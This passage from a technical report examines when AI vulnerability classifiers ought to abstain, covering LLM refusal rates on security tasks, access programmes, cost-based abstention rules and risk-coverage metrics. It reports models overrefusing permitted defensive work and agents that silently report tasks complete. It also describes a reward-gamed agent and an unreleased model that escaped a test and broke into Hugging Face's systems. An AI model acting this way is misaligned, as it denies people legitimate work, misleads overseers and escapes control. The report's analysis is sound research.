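| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With stated authorization / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |

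The highest refusal rate was for system hardening, a purely protective task that involves changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. The vulnerability category included prompts with words such as "vulnerability", "CVE" or "exploit". That covers much more than code review, so the 22.7% refusal rate doesn't measure how often models refuse to classify functions.

The attack vocabulary was a list of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Prompts containing any of these words were refused at a much higher rate, but they account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained at least one of the words and drew about 36 of the 291 refusals, so about seven-eighths of the refusals came on prompts with none of them.

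A second analysis by Campbell and colleagues supports this. They trained programs to predict refusals and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program given only the prompt's attack words and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. They conclude that the models reacted to how similar a request was overall to harmful ones.

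Users who said they had authorization, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers' attempts to trick them. A follow-up experiment on refused prompts was consistent with this, but they report no control that resubmitted the same prompts unchanged. Such a control matters because rerunning only refused prompts can only lower the refusal rate. The highest rate in the study, 50.0% for prompts with both attack vocabulary and stated authorization, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

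### How the study detected refusals

Campbell and colleagues searched each reply for set phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or "could be used for", and counted any reply with a match as a refusal. A helpful reply that described a file as "potentially malicious" would therefore have counted as a refusal.

Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand to check the method. The phrase search flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, while the majority of the human labellers marked 35% as refusals, and the two methods agreed on 80% of replies. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 flagged replies were real refusals, and so were 5 of the 100 unflagged replies.

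The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may be about right, although Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds. They do so because the search flagged more replies than people did, but that comparison used a sample in which the search had flagged half the replies, far more than the 12.2% it flagged in the full set. If 65% of flagged replies and 5% of the rest are refusals, as in the sample, the rate for the full set is 0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5%, or 12.3%, because the false flags and missed refusals almost cancel. This estimate is rough, since it depends on five missed refusals. The differences between tasks are less certain because useful answers about malware are more likely to contain phrases like "potentially malicious", which would inflate the rate for that category.

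### What developers allowed in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both let ordinary users review code and put tighter limits on work closer to attacking. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), anyone can use its generally available models to review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts. In an October version of that page, Anthropic also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, but warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation. Security professionals whose work is blocked can apply for one of three tiers.

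| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, as tests | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government |

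Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities remain prohibited in every tier. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI lists secure code review and patching among the uses of standard access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, extends this to advanced vulnerability research. Blue reduces refusals for GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. A team with Blue could therefore lose verdicts by upgrading its model. It could also lose them by forgetting to turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default even after approval.

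So two teams can get different coverage from the same model on the same code. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should state the model, the access tier and the date.

### The case against the restrictions, and the case for them

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on frontier models by August 2026. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), practitioners also complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another, even after verification. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the same article that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. These complaints show that the problem exists, but without measured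 rates they don't show how common it is.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes the best-known case. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company's response was delayed while it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

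The developers' case for safeguards starts with what their models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more at launch than it ultimately intended, and accepted this to guard against misuse.

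Anthropic deliberately makes a similar trade. According to its account of Fable 5's safeguards, its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and this margin is larger than for earlier models. Trusting users who say they have permission would weaken the protection, since an attacker can say the same. Anthropic therefore lists it as a step backwards that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The access programmes use an identity review instead of relying on what users say in the conversation. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that releasing a model to selected defenders first also gives them time to fix flaws before similar models spread.

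Much of the disagreement is about how much a restricted model adds to what attackers already have. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic partly accepts the underlying principle, since its policy for Fable 5 favours allowing searches for flaws that many widely available models can find. If Bianco is right about the gap, that policy should block fewer searches.

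### Are refused functions more likely to be vulnerable?

If models tend to refuse to review code that has real flaws, the code left unreviewed is riskier than average. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, argues that safeguards' responses can point to issues defenders can act on. This general claim does not establish how often refused code is flawed.

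Anthropic's policy gives another reason to expect a link between refusals and flaws in the code. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If they work as intended, they will block the discovery of some of the subtlest flaws. But a filter may also react to the subject of the code. It might stop a review of password-handling code whether or not the code has a flaw, much as the 2024 models refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

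A modest link between refusal and vulnerability would be useful even if most refused code were safe. Suppose a project has 100 vulnerable functions and 9,900 safe ones, and a model refuses 10% of the vulnerable functions and 1% of the safe ones. It refuses 10 vulnerable functions and 99 safe ones, so about 9% of the refused functions are vulnerable, compared with 1% of the project. That is a good reason to review refused functions first, but treating each refusal as a VULNERABLE verdict would raise about ten false alarms for every vulnerable function it flagged.

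Campbell and colleagues' data can't settle the question, because their prompts aren't labeled as containing safe or vulnerable code. A test would need functions known to be safe or vulnerable, the same prompt for each, and coverage calculated separately for each class, counting only refusals as abstentions. It should also compare functions on similar subjects, to separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of a sensitive subject.

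### Refusals inside an automated pipeline

When a model refuses a request, a person can explain the task further or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may instead fail silently, reporting the task complete while leaving a system exposed.

When Anthropic's classifiers refuse a request in a batch, the API returns it as a "succeeded" result, so ordinary monitoring can miss the refusal. If the imaginary project's 10,000 functions were processed overnight, a dashboard that counted only errors would show none, even though 109 functions had not been reviewed. Anthropic therefore advises developers to track refusals separately.

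One refusal can also lead an audit to lose more than one verdict. Anthropic warns that if a conversation continues after a classifier refusal without a reset, the refusals will continue too. An agent that reads a project file by file in one conversation could therefore lose every file after the first refusal. At OpenAI, repeated flags can lead to a temporary suspension, which may apply to a whole organisation if it does not identify its individual users. Coverage would then fall to zero, even for code that no filter had flagged. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that these checks can delay a reply, so a pipeline with a short time limit might time out even when the model would have answered.

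The log should separate refusals by the model, blocks by a filter, account suspensions and unreadable replies, rather than recording them all as UNKNOWN, because they call for different responses. Unlike a reply that was cut off or misread, a refused function needs a fallback, and a team with many refusals may need to apply for a different access tier. The log should also record which model produced each verdict. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor their refusal rates too. A sudden rise after a model update could mean that the safeguards have changed, even if the team's code and prompts have not.

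## When is it better to abstain than to answer?

A classifier should abstain on a function when passing it to a fallback has a lower expected loss than acting on the classifier's best guess. The decision therefore depends on the fallback as much as on the classifier's uncertainty. Abstaining gains nothing if nobody will examine the unjudged code. When a reliable check takes little effort, abstaining can be the better choice even if the classifier is probably right.

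### Chow's rule with unequal costs

C. K. Chow's work on character readers leads to a rule for when to abstain. Let p be the probability that a function is vulnerable, given all the information available to the classifier. The loss is a for a false alarm, b for a miss, c for an abstention, and zero for a correct verdict.

| Response | Cost if vulnerable | Cost if safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
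| SAFE | b | 0 | pb |
| VULNERABLE | 0 | a | (1 − p)a |
| Abstain | c | c | c |

Abstaining beats SAFE when c < pb, which means p > c/b. It beats VULNERABLE when c < (1 − p)a, which means p < 1 − c/a. The classifier should therefore abstain when

c/b < p < 1 − c/a

Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and an abstention costs half as much as a false alarm, so a = 1, b = 20 and c = 0.5. The classifier should then abstain when 0.025 < p < 0.5. Here are the expected costs for three functions.

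| p | SAFE | VULNERABLE | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | SAFE |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 0.70 | 14.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | VULNERABLE |

With the same costs, a classifier that cannot abstain should flag any function with p above a/(a + b), or 4.8%. Over most of the abstention range, abstaining therefore replaces a VULNERABLE verdict and avoids false alarms. It replaces a SAFE verdict only when p is between 2.5% and 4.8%.

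*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simpler rule for when both kinds of error cost 1 and abstaining costs c, which is to abstain when p, the probability of a positive label, is between c and 1 − c. According to the paper, the classifier doesn't need an exact estimate of p. If c is 0.2, any function with p above 0.8 gets a positive label, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

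Even that much is hard to get from a language model that writes only SAFE or VULNERABLE. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in routing support requests. Its method routes a ticket automatically only if a confidence score passes a threshold, and it counts agreement among several predictors as one sign of confidence.

Developers can instead train a model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A separate threshold is also easier to adjust when a team's costs change, because it doesn't require retraining the model.

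### The cost of abstaining is the cost of the fallback

In Chow's rule, c is the loss from whatever happens after the classifier abstains. If a reviewer spends as long on an unjudged function as on a false alarm, then c = a and the upper limit, 1 − c/a, is zero, so the classifier does at least as well by flagging every doubtful function. Abstaining is better than flagging only if the fallback causes a smaller loss than a false alarm, perhaps because the fallback is automatic or because a false alarm also delays a release.

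If there is no fallback and the pipeline ships unjudged code, the abstention cost c is no longer fixed. It is 0 if the function is safe and b if it is vulnerable, so the expected cost is pb. Answering SAFE has the same expected cost, so abstaining is never better than that answer, and it can be much worse than flagging the function. At p = 0.10, an abstention that nobody follows up has an expected cost of 2.00, compared with 0.90 for a VULNERABLE verdict.

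If a pipeline blocks code that the classifier abstains on and never examines it, an abstention has the same effect as a VULNERABLE verdict, except that the developer gets no explanation of what might be wrong.

Most fallbacks also make mistakes. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives thresholds for cases where the cost of rejecting an input depends on its true class, which covers a reviewer who overlooks some flaws. Suppose a review costs r and the reviewer misses a share m of the vulnerable functions but raises no false alarms. Abstaining then costs r + pmb, and it is the cheapest choice when

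r / (b(1 − m)) < p < (a − r) / (a + mb)

The range shrinks quickly as m rises, here with r = 0.5 and the same a and b as before.

| Share of flaws the reviewer misses | Abstain when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% and 50% |
| 10% | 2.8% and 16.7% |
| 25% | 3.3% and 8.3% |
| 50% | Never |

This calculation assumes that someone fixes every vulnerability the classifier flags. A reviewer who overlooks flaws in code the classifier abstained on would probably also dismiss some correct flags, which would reduce the benefit of flagging and make the range wider than the table shows.

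Recent work outside code review also accounts for the human reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the cost of review and the expert's error rate to derive break-even points for deferring to an expert. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a business can deploy an AI agent, tests the agent and its human reviewers as one system, then selects the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target.

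### When the function alone doesn't settle the question

The best reason to abstain is that the code in the prompt may not contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, tested how common this is. Two security researchers examined 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled vulnerable, and concluded that 151 actually were. For all 151, they needed information from outside the function to identify the flaw.

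For example, a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero. The function's code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero, because every caller might check first. The problem also affects safe functions, since Risse and colleagues found that 82 of 90 could be vulnerable in the right context.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, got a lower figure. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each of 138 vulnerable functions contained enough code for a correct verdict, and it judged that 99 (71.7%) did not. Claude also had a summary of the confirmed defect, which may have made some functions look easier to judge than they would be for a reviewer without the summary. In 60% of those 99 cases, the missing evidence was mostly inside a function that the code calls, and in 19% it was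 in checks made by a caller.

Abstaining isn't always the right choice when context is missing. Suppose the classifier can't see the callers of the `strcpy` function. If one in ten functions like it is exploitable, p is 10% and the example costs favour abstaining. If only one in a hundred is, they favour answering SAFE, even though the classifier knows no more about the callers.

When a prompt allows only two labels, models differ in how they handle doubt about code they can't see. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Gemini flagged functions more readily on plausible local evidence, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more often withheld a VULNERABLE verdict when it depended on unseen code. Gemini caught 12 vulnerable samples that no other model caught, but it also raised more false alarms. In another case, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that confirming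 a flaw would require a missing helper function, then gave the non-vulnerable label, which didn't record that doubt.

A conditional finding preserves more information than a forced label or a bare UNKNOWN. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports potential vulnerabilities that depend on how the rest of the program uses a function. For the TensorFlow Lite function, such a finding might be that the function crashes if a caller passes zero. The fallback then only has to check whether a caller can pass zero, which should lower c.

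### Does adding the missing code help?

If missing context is the problem, supplying it should improve the verdicts. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Without context, nearly all the models had a precision between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance. When given called functions, type declarations and other context, the largest models reached a precision of nearly 0.8.

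One example shows how a single called function can change the verdict. A patched function tries to allocate more memory and then uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded. GPT-4o flagged this as a flaw, which is reasonable because the usual allocation routine returns a null pointer when it fails. But the project's own version of the routine ends the program instead, so the patched function never uses a null pointer.

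However, the rise in precision overstates the effect of context because the scoring also changed. The context-rich prompts marked the relevant lines. If a model flagged patched code for an unrelated reason, the researchers told it to disregard that reason and try again, up to four times. These changes would remove false alarms even if the extra code had no effect.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding interprocedural context. They gave four models functions from 509 known vulnerabilities, alone, with the functions they call, or with their callers. On the same 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 54.0% when it also saw the called functions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed near 98% throughout.

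Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered VULNERABLE would have scored 100%. GPT-4.1 Mini may have become worse at finding flaws, or it may have become less likely to flag any code, which could also have reduced false alarms on safe functions.

The extra code may also have reduced the number of usable verdicts. Lira and colleagues excluded replies in the wrong format. When the models also saw the called functions, the results cover 237 functions for Claude but only 170 for Gemini 3 Flash. If both models received the same functions, Gemini lost at least 28% of its verdicts with the extra code, compared with at least 9.5% when it saw each function alone.

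How the tool selects context probably matters. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that simply adding surrounding code did not solve the problem. For tools that audit whole projects, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced 861 of 5,896 false alarms (14.6%) to context that had been cut short and 63.3% to misjudging the role of a particular point in the program. Abstaining for lack of context would therefore prevent only some of a tool's errors.

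### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

A prompt can offer UNKNOWN as a third label, but models may not use it when they should. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions include math problems with the facts needed to solve them removed. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than versions without that training. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason longer generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention, but the researchers thought it did not fix the underlying problem.

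Those models are now old, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a similar gap between what models recognise and what they say. Models could often tell whether a question was ambiguous when researchers asked them directly, but they rarely mentioned the ambiguity when simply asked the question itself. Adding retrieved documents made models less likely to ask for more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The same may happen in code review, where a few extra files could make a model more confident even if they don't include the relevant caller.

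A tool could therefore ask separately whether the verdict depends on code outside the prompt, before asking for the verdict. None of these experiments tested that approach on code. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. In Zibaeirad's tests, the share of "not sure" results fell from about 20% with chain-of-thought to 9.1% with Think & Verify. The code was the same in both cases, so at most one of those rates can match the share of functions that lacked enough information.

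### How scoring rules encourage guessing

A benchmark can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that is right with probability q scores q − k(1 − q) points on average when it answers, so it should answer only if q > k/(k + 1).

SV-COMP, an annual contest for software verifiers, uses large penalties. A verifier tries either to prove that a program has a certain property, such as never accessing invalid memory, or to find a violation. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists these points, which have applied since 2021.

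| Verifier's answer | If correct | If wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (the property holds) | +2 | −32 | 32/34 = 94.1% |
| False (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 | 16/17 = 94.1% |

A verifier earns zero for any outcome other than a right or wrong answer. Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* lists "unknown" at 0 points for the 2024 contest. The penalty for a wrong "true" or "false" is 16 times the reward for the same answer when it is correct, so both answers require the same confidence. A verifier that runs out of its 15 minutes of processor time also gets zero, which is better than the penalty for a wrong answer.

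The true threshold can be higher than 94.1%. The rules sometimes require a verifier to supply a "witness", which is evidence that another program can check. In those cases, a correct answer earns a reward only if a checker confirms the witness. If checkers confirm only half of a verifier's correct witnesses, its expected reward for a correct answer is halved, and it needs 97.0% confidence to justify answering.

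Under SV-COMP's scoring, abstaining is the best choice when p, the probability of a flaw, is between 0.059 and 0.941. That range suits a contest about proof but poorly fits the example costs in code review. At p = 0.90, a tool tuned to SV-COMP's points would abstain, at an expected cost of 0.50, although flagging the function would have an expected cost of only 0.10.

Training rewards can create the same incentives as test scores. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues trained an agent called VulAgentRL to investigate a function by querying a map of the project's code. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the agent called both the vulnerable and patched versions of a function VULNERABLE in 31.7% of pairs. Also rewarding it for citing relevant evidence and naming the right type of flaw reduced this to 19.0%.

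Under the improved reward, the agent still never scores higher by abstaining. A report that the software cannot read scores 0, while a readable report with the wrong verdict scores at least 0 and can gain points for its evidence.

### Reviewer hours for 10,000 functions

The cost of a human fallback depends mostly on coverage. Take the earlier example of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and a classifier with 70% recall that flags 10% of safe functions. Suppose it abstains equally often on vulnerable and safe code, and its error rates on the functions it judges don't change with coverage.

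Risse and colleagues offer a rough guide to the time per review. Their two researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, which is about 15 minutes per function for each researcher if the 150 hours is their combined time. That is optimistic for new code, because they could consult the patch that fixed each function and a reviewer of new code could not.

| | 95% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
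| Functions without a verdict | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hours to review them | 125 | 500 |
| Functions the classifier flags | 1,007 | 848 |
| Hours to review those | 252 | 212 |
| Total hours | 377 | 712 |
| Vulnerabilities found, if reviewers make no mistakes | 71.5 | 76 |

Lower coverage adds 335 hours of work and finds 4.5 more vulnerabilities on average, or about 75 hours for each additional one. If a false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss, a miss in this example is equivalent to only ten hours of work, so the extra reviews aren't worth it. Chow's rule gives the same answer. Because this classifier abstains at random, only 1% of the functions it leaves unjudged are vulnerable, below the 2.5% threshold. The reviewers' time would be much better spent if the classifier abstained on functions with a 10% chance of being vulnerable.

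A team can also run a second tool or a stronger model on the unjudged functions and have a person check only the ones it flags. The next table compares policies for the 2,000 functions left unjudged at 80% coverage, of which 20 are vulnerable. The error rates for the second tool and the stronger model are invented.

| Fallback | Vulnerabilities missed | Functions a person checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
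| Treat as SAFE | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat as VULNERABLE | 0 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Second tool (finds 70%, flags 10% of safe code) | 6 | 212 | 53 |
| Stronger model (finds 90%, flags 5% of safe code) | 2 | 117 | 29 |
| Person | 0 | 2,000 | 500 |

Treating unjudged functions as VULNERABLE creates the same work as sending them to a person, if a person checks every flag. If developers instead have to change whatever the tool flags, they will rewrite 1,980 safe functions.

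The automatic options look best here, but only if they do as well on the leftover functions as on ordinary code. A second tool may do poorly on the same functions, or flag nearly all of them, as ModelAudit did with the model files that ModelScan left unfinished. A stronger model won't help much if the answer depends on a caller that isn't in either model's input.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists collecting more data as another fallback, alongside consulting a human expert or a more powerful model. For code, that could mean retrieving the functions that call the one being audited. If a reply reached the length limit, rerunning it with a higher limit may be enough.

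### Looking for evidence before abstaining

In August 2026, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, described a language-model judge that looks for more information before it gives up. The judge decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, in up to three steps:

1. It gives a verdict from its own knowledge. The software accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts, is below a threshold.
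2. Otherwise, the software searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the software marks the case for human review.

The researchers used questions with known answers to set both thresholds so that the error rate among accepted verdicts would stay below a chosen target. These are some of the coverage figures for a 20% target when the judges assessed answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

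| Judge and question set | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0% | 14% |

With retrieval, the judge gave many verdicts it would otherwise have withheld, although retrieval made it less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. But a 20% error rate would be high for security work, and the target counts misses and false alarms equally. With a 5% target, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of any question set, even with retrieval. Badshah and colleagues did not have people review the remaining cases, so their results don't show what that review would cost.

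They also tested only factual questions. VulAgentRL does the equivalent of the retrieval step for code by looking up callers, called functions and the path data takes through the program. It gave correct verdicts on both versions in 37.8% of pairs, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in that test. It still got at least one verdict wrong in most pairs, and it can't abstain when its search is inconclusive.

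## How can tools that abstain at different rates be compared?

The fairest way to compare tools that abstain at different rates is to have each one answer the same share of the same inputs. This requires a confidence score for every verdict, so that the tool that answers more can withhold its least confident verdicts until the shares match.

Suppose one vulnerability classifier has an F1 of 0.70 at 95% coverage and another has an F1 of 0.80 at 40% coverage. The second may be better at recognising flaws, or it may score higher because it answered only the easy cases or a different mix of vulnerable and safe code. If the first answered only the 40% of cases it was most confident about, its F1 might rise to 0.90.

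Counting errors over all inputs can favor a tool simply because it rarely answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

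### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted verdicts, as verdicts are accepted one at a time from most to least confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a second measure, generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that are both answered and wrong. Here are both measures for ten imaginary verdicts.

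| Coverage | Confidence of newest verdict | Verdict | True label | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | SAFE | Safe | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.97 | SAFE | Safe | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.95 | VULNERABLE | Vulnerable | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.92 | SAFE | Safe | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.90 | SAFE | Vulnerable | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 0.84 | SAFE | Safe | 16.7% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.78 | VULNERABLE | Vulnerable | 14.3% | 10% |
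| 80% | 0.70 | SAFE | Safe | 12.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.62 | VULNERABLE | Vulnerable | 11.1% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.55 | VULNERABLE | Safe | 20% | 20% |

A threshold of 0.90 accepts five of the ten verdicts, one of them wrong, so selective risk is 1/5 and generalized risk is 1/10. As the threshold drops further, selective risk falls because the additional accepted verdicts are correct. Generalized risk never falls as coverage grows, because accepting more verdicts cannot remove an error.

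### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often summarise the curve by its area, called AURC, where lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual estimate as the mean of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. For the ten verdicts above, that mean is 0.095.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrite AURC as a weighted sum of errors. Among ten verdicts, an error in the most confident one has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, because it affects selective risk at every coverage, while an error in the least confident one has a weight of 0.1.

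Traub and colleagues object that AURC puts far too much weight on confident errors, so a tool can score better on it than a rival that is both more accurate and better at ranking its own errors. They measure ranking by AUROC_f, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Two imaginary tools with ten verdicts each show the problem with AURC.

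| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranks of wrong verdicts | 1st, 10th | 4th, 5th, 7th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC_f | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.242 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.155 |

Tool B is worse on accuracy and ranking but has the better AURC, because Tool A's most confident verdict is wrong. Traub and colleagues found the same reversal between two methods on a standard set of images. Four confident errors, out of 446, produced the main peaks in the curve of the method with the worse AURC, and the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Mislabelling is a serious concern for vulnerability datasets, since Risse and colleagues judged that only about half of the functions they examined that were labelled vulnerable truly were. If a classifier confidently and correctly judged one of the others not vulnerable,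 the verdict would be counted as a confident error and could make its AURC much worse.

The remedy that Traub and colleagues propose is AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalized risk. When each verdict is simply right or wrong, it depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC_f:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

Eight of the ten verdicts in the first table are right, so accuracy is 0.8. The right verdict has higher confidence in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, so AUROC_f is 0.75. The first term is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the second is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, which gives an AUGRC of 0.06. AUGRC would be 0.10 with random confidence scores, where AUROC_f is 0.5, and 0.02 with perfect ranking. AUGRC is the probability that, of two verdicts drawn at random, the first is wrong and more confident than the second.

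The choice of measure can change the ranking. When Traub and colleagues used AUGRC instead of AURC to rank 13 ways of scoring confidence, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

AUGRC still combines accuracy with the ability to rank predictions by confidence. A classifier with 90% accuracy and random confidence scores gets 0.05, which is better than the 0.06 of a classifier with 65% accuracy and perfect ranking, since lower is better. A team that plans to send half its code to reviewers might prefer the second classifier, which would make no errors at 50% coverage. AUGRC also averages over coverages that a team would never use, so Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

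### Curves that show missed vulnerabilities

Both areas usually count every error equally, which hides misses when vulnerable code is rare. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, a program that labels everything SAFE with random confidence has an AUGRC of 0.005, which looks excellent.

The ten verdicts show why security needs separate curves for each class. Four of the ten functions are vulnerable.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Vulnerable functions answered | Vulnerable functions found | Safe functions answered |
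|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 50% | 20% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 70% | 14.3% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 90% | 11.1% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 100% | 20% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

At 40% coverage, the classifier makes no errors but finds only one of the four vulnerabilities. A useful report would therefore plot three things against coverage: recall over all vulnerable functions, the miss rate among the vulnerable functions that received a verdict, and the false alarm rate among the safe ones. Generalized risk can also weight errors unequally, such as 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, but the short formula for AUGRC then no longer applies.

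Abstaining can change a tool's detection rate a lot while barely changing its false alarm rate, so a false alarm curve alone can miss the effect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, tested a program that cannot verify 12% to 14% of entries. Leaving those entries out raised its detection rate from 82.0% to 99.2%, while its false alarm rate went from 5.1% to 5.6%.

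F1 is a poor guide to how well a security tool abstains, and the best evidence for this comes from malware detection. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of a method that rejects doubtful apps, using 30 months of data. The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, withholding the least confident verdicts lowered F1 on the rest, possibly in part because the withheld verdicts included many correct detections of malware, and only a tenth of the apps were malware.

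### Comparing tools at the same coverage

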